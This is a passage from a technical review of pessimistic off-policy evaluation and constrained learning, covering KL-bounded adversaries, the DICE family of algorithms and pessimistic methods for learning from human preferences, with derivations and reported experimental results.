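Any distribution that could have produced the data has this property, but the weights in the table above lack it. They reduce the share of records about C from 10 per cent to 7.5 per cent, and the reweighted ratios then average only 0.88. This amounts to assuming that the new policy's probabilities add up to 0.88 and counting the missing 12 per cent of its answers as defeats. No evidence about raters' preferences could support that assumption, since the developer knows both policies and can compute their probabilities.

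Ruling it out adds a constraint, Σ_i q_i ρ(y_i) = 1, and a second price, β. The weights become proportional to

exp( −ρ(y_i) · (label_i − β) / χ ).

Without the constraint, defeats for C and A had the same weight because both contribute zero. With the constraint, when β is between 0 and 1, a defeat for C gains more weight than a defeat for A, which offsets the weight that C's wins lose. The adversary can still make C lose most of the time, but it can no longer reduce how often C appears.

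For a small radius, the only change to the formula is that the variance of v gives way to the variance of v − βρ, with β chosen to make it as small as possible:

β = Cov(v, ρ) / Var(ρ) = 0.92 / 1.87 = 0.49.

The variance falls from 1.17 to 0.72, and the approximate bound rises from 0.34 to 0.52 − √(2 × 0.0135 × 0.72), or 0.38. The exact bound is also about 0.38. Part of the variation in v came from how often answers with large ratios appeared, and the constraint removes that part because the developer already knows the correct average. This β is the additive baseline that Jeunen and Gupta subtract from every label, estimated here from the sample. The coverage radius stays at 2.71/(2N), so the developer gets a tighter bound at the same nominal confidence.

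Dai and colleagues include the requirement in the single-decision version of CoinDICE, which is the closest to preference data. In their main setting of sequential decisions, the requirement is mathematically redundant, but they recommend it because it makes the optimisation easier and the estimates better.

The requirement that the ratios average 1 can also be impossible to meet. If C had not appeared in the data, the observed ratios would be 1/3 and 1, and their weighted average could be 1 only if the weights ignored A altogether, which would put them far outside any small radius. *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, 2019) covers problems in which a system learns the reward only of the action it took, as with the search and advertising logs above. It solves the problem of the unmet requirement by allowing the adversary one record that is not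 in the data. This record has the largest or smallest ratio that could occur and, for the lower bound, a reward of zero. In the case without C, it would be a comparison that C lost.

They can do this because they keep Owen's direction of the KL divergence, measured from the data to the adversary's distribution. In that direction, the divergence stays finite when the adversary gives weight to an unseen record, but becomes infinite when it takes all the weight from a seen one. The reverse is true in the direction used in the derivation above. If the reference policy had won all 100 of its comparisons, every v would equal 1, no reweighting of the data could lower the average, and the bound derived above would be 1 at any radius. Karampatziakis and colleagues' bound would be lower than 1, as it should be after only 100 comparisons. For ordinary data and a small radius, the two directions give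 nearly the same answer.

### Coverage and learning in experiments

Karampatziakis and colleagues tested the coverage of their intervals on 40 classification datasets. They turned each dataset into logs by letting a policy guess labels and recording only whether each guess was right. They built 60 intervals per dataset, 2,400 in total, with a nominal coverage of 95 per cent. The empirical likelihood intervals contained the true value 97.5 per cent of the time. Intervals based on the normal distribution were about as wide but contained it only 91.2 per cent of the time. A cruder method, which first rounds each weight and reward to one of two extremes, reached 99.6 per cent with intervals almost three times as wide. The policies were fixed before the evaluation, so the experiment supports the guarantee for fixed policies but does not address selection.

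They then trained policies to maximise the lower bound at 95 per cent confidence, with no tuning, and compared them with a strong baseline learner under seven ways of collecting the logs. Over the 280 combinations of dataset and collection method, the lower bound gave a significantly better policy in 99, a significantly worse one in 28, and no significant difference in 153. Maximising their point estimate instead gave 57 better and 16 worse, so the lower bound led to both more improvements and more harm. When the logging policy was a mixture of 32 models, the lower bound did worse than the baseline on ten datasets and better on four.

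Dai and colleagues built CoinDICE for a harder problem, in which each action affects later situations and the log does not record how likely each action was. It estimates the ratios and the adversary's weights together. In a simple test with two actions, the logging policy chose the better action 55 per cent of the time and the policy under evaluation chose it 95 per cent of the time. Over 200 random datasets for each setting, CoinDICE's coverage was close to the intended level and its intervals were narrower than those of the alternatives. The bootstrap also came close to the intended coverage but did worse on small datasets. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm for which the method needs a neural network, CoinDICE's coverage was worse, and Dai and colleagues suspect that the optimisation had not found the optimum.

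*Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* tested the KL worst case as a training objective, on the four kinds of data that Swaminathan and Joachims had used. All the methods in the table clip the importance ratios, and the figures are wrong labels per test item, averaged over 20 runs:

| Training objective | Scene | Yeast | RCV1-Topics | TMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy, no further training | 1.529 | 5.542 | 1.462 | 3.435 |
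| Weighted estimate alone | 1.163 | 4.658 | 0.930 | 2.776 |
| Variance penalty (POEM) | 1.157 | 4.535 | 0.918 | 2.191 |
| KL worst case, fixed χ | 1.146 | 4.604 | 0.922 | 2.136 |
| KL worst case, fixed ε | 1.128 | 4.553 | 0.783 | 2.126 |

The last two rows differ in whether χ or the radius ε stays fixed during training. With χ fixed, the adversary moves further from the data when the policy's contributions vary more, and the penalty is roughly proportional to their variance. With ε fixed, the algorithm recomputes χ = s/√(2ε) at every step, and the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation. The fixed-ε version beat POEM on three of the four datasets, and the fixed-χ version beat it on two.

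Most of these margins are small. On Scene, moving from the plain weighted estimate to the best pessimistic method removes 0.035 errors per item, while a model trained on all the correct labels makes 0.646 errors per item. The advantage over POEM was clearest with few logged records and disappeared as the logs grew, as the theory predicts, because all these divergences lead to the same variance penalty in large samples. The radius was set by cross-validation rather than the chi-squared formula, so the experiments show that the KL worst case is a useful penalty but do not test whether it gives a valid bound.

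### The log-sum-exponential estimator

Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, arrived at the same inner formula from a different concern. They wanted an estimate that a few enormous values could not ruin, and proposed

(1/λ) ln( (1/N) Σ_i exp(λ v_i) ), with λ < 0.

Setting λ = −1/χ turns this into −χ ln( (1/N) Σ_i exp(−v_i/χ) ), which is the dual objective without its last term, −χε. When v_i is very large, exp(−v_i/χ) is almost zero, so increasing v_i further hardly changes the result. The formula also describes an adversary whose divergence is not limited but is penalized by χ per unit.

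The log-sum-exponential estimate is a lower bound only after χε is subtracted. At χ = 5.2 in the example, the estimate is 0.43, slightly above the true win rate of 0.42. Subtracting χε, which is 0.07, gives the lower bound of 0.36. A developer who fixes χ and leaves out χε has a cautious estimate with no stated level of confidence.

Behnamnia and colleagues also prove that this estimate's variance never exceeds that of the plain weighted estimate, and that if the second moment of v is finite, its average falls short of the true value by at most E[v²]/(2χ). For the policy in the example, E[v²] is 0.94, so with χ = 10 the shortfall is at most 0.047. If χ grows with the square root of the number of records, this bias shrinks to zero at the same rate as the sampling error.

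Their main theorem concerns regret, the difference in true value between the best policy in a finite set and the one with the highest estimate. Regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√N when the second moment is finite, and more slowly when only a lower moment is finite. The theorem accounts for selection through the logarithm of the number of policies. But a small regret means only that the chosen policy is nearly as good as the best one in the set, which may itself have a win rate below the threshold.

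In a simulation with 100 draws per run from a heavy-tailed distribution with a true mean of 1, the plain average had a mean squared error of 1.32 over 10,000 runs, compared with 0.07 for the log-sum-exponential estimate with χ = 10. But the log-sum-exponential estimate had a bias of 0.16, which remained at 10,000 draws because χ stayed fixed. Importance ratios can produce such heavy tails, but preference labels can't because they are only 0 or 1.

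Behnamnia and colleagues also trained classifiers of handwritten characters from logged guesses, in ten settings that differed in the quality of the logging policy and in how much noise they added to the rewards or to the recorded probabilities. Their estimator was the most accurate of seven methods in five of the ten settings. It didn't come first in either of the two settings with clean logs, where one rival beat it by 0.7 and 0.02 percentage points. It did best relative to the others when the recorded probabilities were very noisy and the logging policy was the weaker one, reaching 82.2 per cent accuracy against 81.1 per cent for the next best method. Errors in the recorded probabilities are likely in preference tuning, because the logged answers often didn't come from the starting model. The coverage radius doesn't account for these errors, because it is calculated as if every ratio were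 correct.

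## Constraining the bound instead of the estimate: offline control, 2022 to 2025

Karampatziakis and colleagues trained policies to maximise a lower bound on reward. Lee and colleagues instead took the bound that CoinDICE had used to evaluate finished policies and made it a constraint in training. Their algorithm, COptiDICE, maximises an ordinary estimate of reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of cost under a limit. MOPO later applied the same approach to preferences.

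### Offline control with a cost limit

A controller, such as the software that moves a robot, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and arrives in a new state. Each step brings a reward and sometimes a cost, for example when a joint moves too fast. In offline constrained reinforcement learning, developers have only a log of such steps from earlier controllers. They want a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. They can't test it first because that would be dangerous or expensive.

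A limit on average cost is a fairly weak form of safety. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that it restricts the total amount of violation but does not address violations in individual states. Similarly, a win-rate threshold averaged over many prompts does not address low win rates on individual prompts.

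Actions in this setting affect which states come later, so the importance ratio has to cover states as well as actions. Write d_π(s, a) for the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, and d_D(s, a) for the share of logged records with that state and action. The ratio is

ρ(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a),

and the average of ratio times cost over the log estimates the policy's cost. With language models, a developer can compute the ratio from the two models' probabilities. Here nobody knows exactly how the surroundings respond to an action, so the algorithm has to learn the ratios from the log.

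Lee and colleagues do this by searching over d directly:

maximise over d: average reward under d − τ · D(d ‖ d_D)

subject to: average cost under d ≤ limit, and the flow condition.

D is a divergence (the chi-squared divergence in their small problems), and τ sets the price of departing from the logged data, as before. The flow condition, usually called the Bellman-flow constraint, ensures that some real policy could produce d. The time a policy spends in a state has to match how often it gets there:

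time in s = (1 − γ) · chance of starting in s + γ · chance of arriving in s.

The discount factor γ (0.95 in the small problems) gives later steps less weight, as if the controller restarted with probability 1 − γ after every step.

With a multiplier λ on the cost limit and a price ν(s) on the flow condition for each state, the best ratios under the chi-squared divergence have a closed form:

ρ(s, a) = max( 0, 1 + e(s, a)/τ ).

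Here e(s, a) is the action's advantage, which equals the reward minus λ times the cost, plus γ times the expected ν of the next state, minus ν of the current state. An action with zero advantage keeps a ratio of 1, and the policy never takes an action whose advantage is below −τ. Earlier methods had to train a policy, a value network and the multiplier together, each with a different objective, which was often unstable. The closed form reduces the problem to one convex minimisation over ν and λ, as long as the constraint applies to the estimated cost.

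### Why cost gets a bound and reward does not

Lee and colleagues had already made the argument that Agnihotri and colleagues apply to primary and secondary objectives. Reward estimates need only rank actions correctly, but training compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit. Overestimating every reward by 0.02 doesn't change which policy is chosen, whereas underestimating every cost by 0.02 means that a limit of 0.1 admits policies with a true cost of 0.12.

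The multiplier makes training even less sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If the reward estimates were all double their true values, λ could double too. This would keep the trade-off between reward and cost the same, but the penalty for departing from the data would be relatively weaker.

The argument doesn't remove the optimizer's curse from the reward estimate, because errors usually differ between policies. COptiDICE uses the divergence penalty to limit the effect. The remaining error reduces the reward, which a developer may be able to accept, whereas an error in the cost estimate breaks the one requirement the developer set.

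### An adversary that respects the flow

Cost should be low, so the adversary now raises the estimate and the result is an upper bound. Lee and colleagues considered getting this bound from the bootstrap, but that would require a separate off-policy evaluation for every resampled dataset. They instead used the KL-bounded adversary, which chooses the weights q_i that maximize the weighted average of ρ_i · cost_i.

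The adversary must also obey the flow condition. For every state s, the weights have to satisfy

The sum of q_i ρ_i over records in s equals (1 − γ) times the sum of q_i over records whose episode started in s, plus γ times the sum of q_i ρ_i over records that led to s.

Without this condition, the adversary could give a dangerous state more weight no matter how rarely the policy reached it. The condition still lets the adversary make visits to that state more common, but only if it also gives more weight to the records of arrivals there.

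Adding up the condition over all states gives the requirement from the single-decision case. Every record belongs to one state, started from one state and led to one state, so the sum is

Σ q_i ρ_i = (1 − γ) + γ Σ q_i ρ_i,

which means that Σ q_i ρ_i = 1. The reweighted ratios have to average 1, and this is why the separate requirement was redundant in CoinDICE's sequential setting. The argument fails when γ = 1, because the two sums then cancel. For that case, Lee and colleagues add a normalising condition to the policy's problem but leave the adversary's objective as it was. The adversary can then push the average ratio above 1, which makes the bound looser than necessary.

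The dual formula carries over with its signs reversed and a multiplier for each state instead of the single multiplier β. COptiDICE solves an easier problem than CoinDICE because it already has ratios from its policy step, holds them fixed, and solves only the dual's minimisation. CoinDICE starts from a policy with unknown ratios, which change whenever the adversary changes how the environment appears to behave, so it also needs an outer maximisation over the ratios.

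This shortcut saves computation, but the coverage theorem applies to CoinDICE's problem, in which the ratios adjust to the adversary. Lee and colleagues set ε by hand and prove no coverage for their bound. In the same year, Polosky, Da Silva and colleagues published *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization* (2022), which gives finite-sample confidence bounds on a policy's cost. They criticised existing techniques for guaranteeing only convergence to a point estimate.

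### Training with the bound

COptiDICE draws a batch of records at each step and makes four kinds of update:

1. It adjusts the state prices ν for a reward of r − λc, which gives new ratios.
2. It adjusts the dual variable χ and the adversary's state prices, which gives a new upper bound on the cost of the policy with those ratios.
3. It raises λ if the bound is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the bound is under the limit.
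4. It trains the policy to imitate the logged actions, with each action weighted by its ratio.

The simpler version constrains the estimate. It skips the second update and compares the average of the ratio times the cost with the limit. Lee and colleagues ran both versions, so their experiments isolate the effect of the bound.

The bound affects the policy only through λ. If two actions have the same average cost in the log, they get the same cost penalty, even if one average comes from three records and the other from 3,000. The adversary's weights could show which records make the bound high, but the policy update doesn't use them. When the bound is too high, COptiDICE penalizes cost more heavily everywhere. The variance penalty of Swaminathan and Joachims, by contrast, steers training away from the choices that make an estimate uncertain.

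Working in batches also weakens the bound. The dual contains the logarithm of an average over the whole dataset. Computing this logarithm on small batches and averaging the results gives a lower number on average, which is unsafe for an upper bound on cost. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this bias and report that batches of about 1,024 records worked well in practice.

### Random problems with a known answer

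The first experiments used small random problems in which the true cost of any policy can be calculated. Each had 50 states and four actions, and only the hardest state to reach gave a reward. The cost limit was 0.1, and one action always had zero cost so that at least one policy could meet the limit. Lee and colleagues built one logging policy with a true cost of 0.09 and another with 0.11, collected between 10 and 2,000 trajectories, and repeated everything 10,000 times.

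When the logging policy was within the limit, the simplest competitor did worst. It estimated a model of the problem from the log and found the best policy for that model. On very small datasets, its policies broke the limit badly and did not improve on the logging policy's reward. The version of COptiDICE that constrains the estimate did better on both because it stayed closer to the data. The version that constrains the bound kept to the limit much more strictly and still earned more reward than the competing algorithms.

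The logging policy with a cost of 0.11 was the harder test, because staying close to the data now meant staying close to a policy that broke the limit. Every method without the bound violated the limit severely, including the version of COptiDICE that constrained the estimate. Only the version that constrained the bound generally met the limit, and on very small datasets it gave up some reward to do so.

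The methods ranked in the same order across several variations of the experiment. Lee and colleagues moved the limit between 0.08 and 0.12, and the methods without the bound failed most often when the limit was low. They also mixed trajectories from both logging policies 80 to 20 and 20 to 80, and the policy that supplied most of the trajectories largely determined how badly the other methods did. Finally, they restricted the logging policy to some of the four actions. When it used only the free action, no method could improve on it, because the log contained no other actions to learn from.

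In these tests the radius was 0.1/N, where N is the number of trajectories, so it fell from 0.01 to 0.00005 as N grew. The radius is hard to translate into a confidence level because the steps in a trajectory, up to 50 of them, depend on one another. For a small radius, the bound adds about √(2εn) standard errors to the estimate, where ε is the radius and n is the number of independent records. If each trajectory counts as one record, the margin is 0.45 standard errors and the nominal one-sided coverage is 67 per cent. If each trajectory had 50 independent steps, the margin would be 3.2 standard errors and the coverage 99.9 per cent. Neither calculation accounts for errors in the learned ratios or for using the same data to choose the policy.

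Lee and colleagues also report cost as a mean over 10,000 runs, which can be below the limit of 0.1 even when many single runs exceed it. A developer with one dataset would want to know how often the trained policy exceeds the limit.

### Simulated robots

The second set of experiments used four tasks from the Real-World RL suite, a collection of simulated control problems with safety constraints: balancing a pole on a cart and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. Each time step that violated the constraint counted as 1, and the limit on the average was 0.1 for the pole and the two-legged walker and 0.3 for the four-legged and humanoid walkers. The logs contained 1,000 or 5,000 episodes from partly trained controllers. Lee and colleagues averaged their results over five runs.

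In the main comparison, 80 per cent of the logged trajectories met the constraint and tended to have low rewards, while the other 20 per cent had high rewards and high costs. Imitating the log was generally safe but produced little reward. A strong offline learner that ignored cost got much more reward, but with no guarantee of staying within the limit. When Lee and colleagues added a cost multiplier to that learner, its reward fell below that of imitation on three of the tasks. COptiDICE still broke the limit frequently when the estimate was constrained. When the bound was constrained instead, it violated the limit less than the other learners and got much more reward than imitation. A larger ε made the policy more conservative, as the theory predicts.

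On the two-legged walker, they also tried datasets in which only 50 or 20 per cent of the trajectories met the constraint. Rewards and costs rose for every method. The version without the bound again failed badly when most of the data violated the constraint, while the version with the bound was more robust. This pattern matches the one in the random problems, although there were only five runs and the neural networks add errors that the adversary does not account for.

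### When the weights are not ratios

The adversary reweights records but takes every ratio as given. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) found in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a popular group of newer variants in this family of algorithms learns weights that are not ratios.

These variants exist because OptiDICE, the unconstrained version of COptiDICE, performs poorly on large problems. In Kim and colleagues' tests on nine datasets from simulated walking robots, OptiDICE scored 49 on average and a variant called SemiDICE scored 75. The difference comes from how the two methods train the state values. Each value appears in the objective twice, once for the state as a current state and once for it as a next state. OptiDICE adjusts both appearances together, which balances time spent in a state against arrivals. SemiDICE uses a semi-gradient, a common way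 to stabilise training that treats the next state's value as a constant.

Kim and colleagues prove what this changes. At the optimum, the derivative of SemiDICE's objective with respect to ν(s) is zero:

Σ_a d_D(s, a) · ( 1 − weight(s, a) ) = 0, for every state s.

The weights therefore average 1 within each state, and the flow condition no longer holds. Each weight is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the logging policy's, so it leaves out any change in how often the policy reaches the state. Kim and colleagues call it a policy correction. In 300 random problems, OptiDICE's weights satisfied the flow condition and SemiDICE's did not. The criticism therefore applies to the semi-gradient variants but not to Lee and colleagues' original COptiDICE, though neural networks satisfy the condition only approximately.

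Suppose that a logging policy spends 10 per cent of its time near a ledge, where each step costs 0.5, and that other steps cost nothing. A new policy acts identically near the ledge but spends 40 per cent of its time there, so its true average cost per step is 0.2. The policy correction is 1 for every step near the ledge, so the estimated average is 0.05, half the limit of 0.1.

A pessimistic bound built on these weights would account for the error only in small samples. To raise the estimate to 0.1, the adversary has to double the share of records near the ledge from 10 to 20 per cent, which takes a KL divergence of 0.044. The coverage radius, 2.71/(2N), is smaller than this once there are more than about 30 independent records. With more data, the bound converges to 0.05, because the radius shrinks and the error in the weights does not. The average ratio is exactly 1, so checking it would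 not reveal the error either.

Adding the flow condition to the adversary's problem can leave it with no solution. Policy corrections break the condition on the logged data, so there may be no distribution within a small radius that satisfies it. The dual then falls without limit, and an algorithm that used its value as an upper bound would treat the policy as safe and reduce λ to zero.

### Repairing the ratios

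Kim and colleagues keep SemiDICE's policy correction and add a second optimisation to find the missing state factor, which is the share of time the new policy spends in each state divided by the logging policy's share. Only one set of state factors satisfies the flow condition for a given policy, and multiplying them by the policy correction gives a valid ratio. The method needs an extra network to avoid bias from single samples. The table gives the error in the estimated return of SemiDICE's policies on three simulated robots. DualDICE and IHOPE are earlier methods for estimating a policy's value.

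| Robot | Policy correction alone | With the state factor | DualDICE | IHOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 90.6 | 20.7 | 58.1 | 78.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 87.6 | 26.4 | 162.8 | 57.9 |
| Walker2d | 111.6 | 9.2 | 20.5 | 90.0 |

They then built a constrained learner, CORSDICE, on the repaired ratios and tested it on 38 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for safe offline learning. CORSDICE stayed within the cost limit on all 38 tasks, while COptiDICE did so on 12. The next table shows averages, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1.

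| Group of tasks | COptiDICE reward | COptiDICE cost | CORSDICE reward | CORSDICE cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21) | 0.48 | 1.78 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.59 | 1.47 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.73 | 1.58 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

These results may not test the pessimistic bound, even though they look bad for it. Kim and colleagues describe COptiDICE as constraining the estimated cost, without the upper bound, so the 12 successes may come from the version that Lee and colleagues had already found unsafe. CORSDICE also constrains an estimate, which suggests that accurate ratios can matter more than pessimism when logs are large.

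The evaluation also helped every method, because Kim and colleagues tuned each one and reported the highest return among the agents that had met the limit in the simulator. A developer with only a log can't select agents that way. Imitating only the safe trajectories was also a strong baseline. It met the limit on 30 of the 38 tasks, though with lower average rewards than CORSDICE.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, moved further from the approach of Lee and colleagues. They consider off-policy cost estimates too unstable, and they count COptiDICE among the methods whose linked optimisations tend either to oscillate or to produce policies so cautious that they earn almost no reward. Their practical algorithm uses no such estimates and chooses λ from a few fixed values by trial and error during training. In Kim and colleagues'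 tests, however, COptiDICE more often incurred too much cost, and its reward was close to zero on only a few tasks.

The missing state factor does not matter when a language model answers single prompts, because the model's answer does not affect which prompt comes next. The ratio of answer probabilities is then the whole ratio. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last answer, so a ratio for the latest answer alone would leave out the change in the messages the model receives, just as the policy correction left out the extra time near the ledge.

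## Pessimism in learning from human preferences: 2023 to 2026

COptiDICE used logs that recorded a reward and a cost at every step. Preference data record only which answer a rater chose, so most methods infer a reward from the comparisons before they train the policy. Besides reweighting records, an adversary can then, for example, choose a different reward that also fits the comparisons or change how much each objective counts. These adversaries protect against different errors, and only some produce a number a developer can compare with a threshold.

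### The worst reward that fits the comparisons

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), the adversary chooses the reward. The method assumes that each answer y has a known list of numerical features φ(y), which a developer could get from a pretrained language model by removing its last layer. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·φ(y), and that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The maximum-likelihood weights, θ̂, make the raters' choices most probable.

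Other weights fit the choices almost as well. Zhu and colleagues collect them in a confidence set that contains the true weights with probability 1 − δ. For each policy, the adversary picks the weights in the set that make its average reward lowest, and training selects the policy with the highest worst case. For a policy that always gives the answer y, the worst case is

worst-case reward(y) = θ̂·φ(y) − f · √( φ(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(y) ).

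Here f is the size of the confidence set, and the matrix Σ measures how much the two answers in each comparison differed in each feature. The penalty is large for an answer whose reward depends on features that rarely differed, because the comparisons contain little information about those features' weights.

Zhu and colleagues give a case with four possible answers in which maximum likelihood fails however much data it has. Leaving out a third feature that no answer uses, the true weights are −1 and 0.1:

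| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Raters compare answers 1 and 2 many times, but answers 2 and 3 only once. Answer 2 is worse than answer 3 but wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight and the policy chooses answer 1 or 2, both of which have rewards at least 1 lower than answer 4's. More comparisons between answers 1 and 2 don't help, because both have the first feature.

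The pessimistic method avoids this mistake. Answer 3 has no features, so its reward is 0 under any weights. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the worst-case rewards of answers 1 and 2 are at most −0.9 and −1, so the method chooses answer 3 or 4 and loses at most 0.1. With more data it settles on answer 4, although no rater saw that answer, because answers 3 and 4 differ only in the second feature, as do answers 1 and 2, which raters compared many times. An adversary that could only reweight records would have found it harder to lower answer 2's reward, because answer 2 won its only comparison with answer 3 and there was no defeat to weight more heavily.

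When the confidence set contains the true weights, the worst-case reward is a lower bound for every policy at once, including the one that training selects. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the selected policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons, as long as the data cover the best policy's features. Both results assume a linear reward, fixed features and the Bradley–Terry model. The constant in front of √(d/n) grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards.

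A simulation of the four-answer problem used 10 to 500 comparisons, with 100 repetitions at each sample size. As the number of comparisons grew, the maximum-likelihood weights converged in the directions that the data covered, but the policy based on them did not improve. The pessimistic policy's loss approached zero.

The confidence set is hard to compute for a neural network because the network's features change during training. For a nonlinear reward, Zhu and colleagues could prove only an error bound that doesn't shrink to zero with more data. They point to the penalty that Ouyang and colleagues had already used to keep the policy near its starting point, and say that their analysis gives a theoretical reason for it. Later researchers have looked for other substitutes for the confidence set. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism when a model picks the best of N sampled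 answers, using a method inspired by random network distillation, in which a network's prediction error indicates how unfamiliar an input is. It proves that this beats ordinary best-of-N sampling, but only in a deliberately simplified setting.

### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the usual form of this penalty can't do the job. A reward model learns from answers that the reference policy gave, so its errors are small on average over those answers. Training then moves the policy to other answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

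Σ_y π(y) |error(y)| ≤ √( Σ_y π(y) ρ(y) ) · √( Σ_y π_ref(y) error(y)² ).

More comparisons reduce the second factor. The first factor is the square root of the average importance ratio under the new policy, and that average equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The typical error can grow by a factor of 1.7 for the earlier policy that favours answer C. It can grow by a factor of about 10 for the policy that gives, 1 per cent of the time, an answer that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, even though this policy has a much smaller KL divergence.

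Such policies also arise easily under a KL penalty. The policy that maximises reward minus τ times the KL divergence multiplies each answer's reference probability by a number proportional to exp(reward/τ). If an answer has a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 and everything else 0, then at τ = 0.05, a standard setting, this policy gives that answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

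Huang and colleagues add half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence in the penalty. The importance ratio then grows roughly in proportion to reward/τ instead of exponentially. At the same τ, the best policy gives the mistaken answer about 18 times in a million.

Their algorithm modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that tunes a policy on comparisons without training a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies

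reward(y) = τ ln ρ(y) + a constant,

so DPO puts τ ln ρ(y) in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy directly. With the stronger penalty, the equation becomes

reward(y) = τ ( ρ(y) + ln ρ(y) ) + a constant,

and the algorithm changes that one expression in the loss, along with clipping extreme values.

A larger τ can't fully make up for the weakness of the KL penalty. Another example from Huang and colleagues has four possible answers and 100 comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe answer, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers once in 200 times, and one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The fourth answer also has a reward of 0. In about 13 per cent of datasets neither rare answer appears, and the fitted reward may then favour the one with reward 0. If it does, the KL-penalised policy at τ = 0.1 gives that answer 60 per cent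 of the time, and its average reward is 0.20, less than the reference policy's 0.255. The chi-squared version averages 0.47. The best possible τ raises the KL version's average only to about 0.42.

Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy's reward can fall short of any other policy's. With a well-chosen τ, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(c/n), where c is the other policy's average importance ratio. The trained policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, answers sampled from the reference policy, bounded rewards and a class of policies that includes the best one under the new penalty. The best τ depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the policy meets a threshold.

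The condition on the source of the answers often fails in practice. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) develops a pessimistic form of DPO that doesn't require knowing which policy produced the answers.

Huang and colleagues compared their algorithm with DPO on summarisation, using a model with one billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline in per cent, averaged over three runs:

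| τ | Passes over the data | Chi-squared version | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the noise. The stronger penalty mainly protects a developer who trains for too long or sets τ too low. Part of the difference between the columns arises because the same τ penalises departure more heavily in the chi-squared version.

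A KL penalty can be too strict as well as too weak. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic, then optimises the policy with no KL penalty. In its experiments, this method found good policies so far from the reference policy that a KL penalty would have excluded them.

### Why the KL ball escapes this criticism

The lower bound on a win rate also uses a KL divergence, but its radius limits the adversary's weights on the records rather than the policy, which the training penalty restrains. The importance ratios enter the bound separately, through each record's contribution to the estimate.

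For a small radius, the margin below the point estimate is proportional to the standard deviation of these contributions. Labels are 0 or 1, so the expected variance is at most the average importance ratio under the new policy, which is the quantity Huang and colleagues use in their argument. The bound is therefore further below the point estimate for a policy that relies on a few large ratios, even if its KL divergence from the reference policy is small.

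The exact bound also handles a single extreme record well. Removing one of N records completely requires a KL divergence of about 1/N, which is within the coverage radius of 1.35/N. If the one-in-a-million answer wins once in 100 records, the adversary can therefore remove almost all of that record's weight. It can't do this for two such wins, so the bound would be about 20, which is impossible for a win rate.

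The criticism does apply to the KL penalty on the primary objective in a method such as MOPO, which puts no lower bound on that objective. Even though a win rate can't exceed 1, at τ = 0.1 the best policy can give an answer up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as often as the reference policy does.

### The worst preference function

Unlike a reward, which gives each answer a single score, a preference function assigns a separate probability to each pair of answers, so it can represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Both reward and preference models are unreliable on answers unlike those in the dataset. To address this, *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) proposes pessimistic objectives that are provably robust to over-optimisation, and two practical algorithms, P3O and PRPO.

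With a fixed comparison policy μ, pessimism about the preference function amounts to the problem

maximise over π: min over p in P of the average of p(y ≻ y′), with y from π and y′ from μ,

where P is the set of preference functions that the data leave plausible. The result is a win rate, which a developer could compare with a threshold. Its usefulness depends on how P connects one pair of answers with another. In the first four-answer example, the linear reward made comparisons between answers 1 and 2 informative about answers 3 and 4. If P allowed any probability for any pair, the adversary could assume that answer 4 always loses to answer 3, because no rater had compared them. Every policy that gave new answers would then have a very low bound.

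General preferences also make learning harder when the opponent isn't fixed. Some methods look for a policy that no opponent beats. Huang and colleagues construct two such problems in which the data cover a best policy well, and prove that any algorithm will do badly on at least one of them, however many comparisons it has. The data don't cover all the opponents, so the algorithm can't learn whether the others beat that policy. A win-rate constraint against μ avoids this difficulty because the dataset contains answers from μ.

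### Reweighting the training examples

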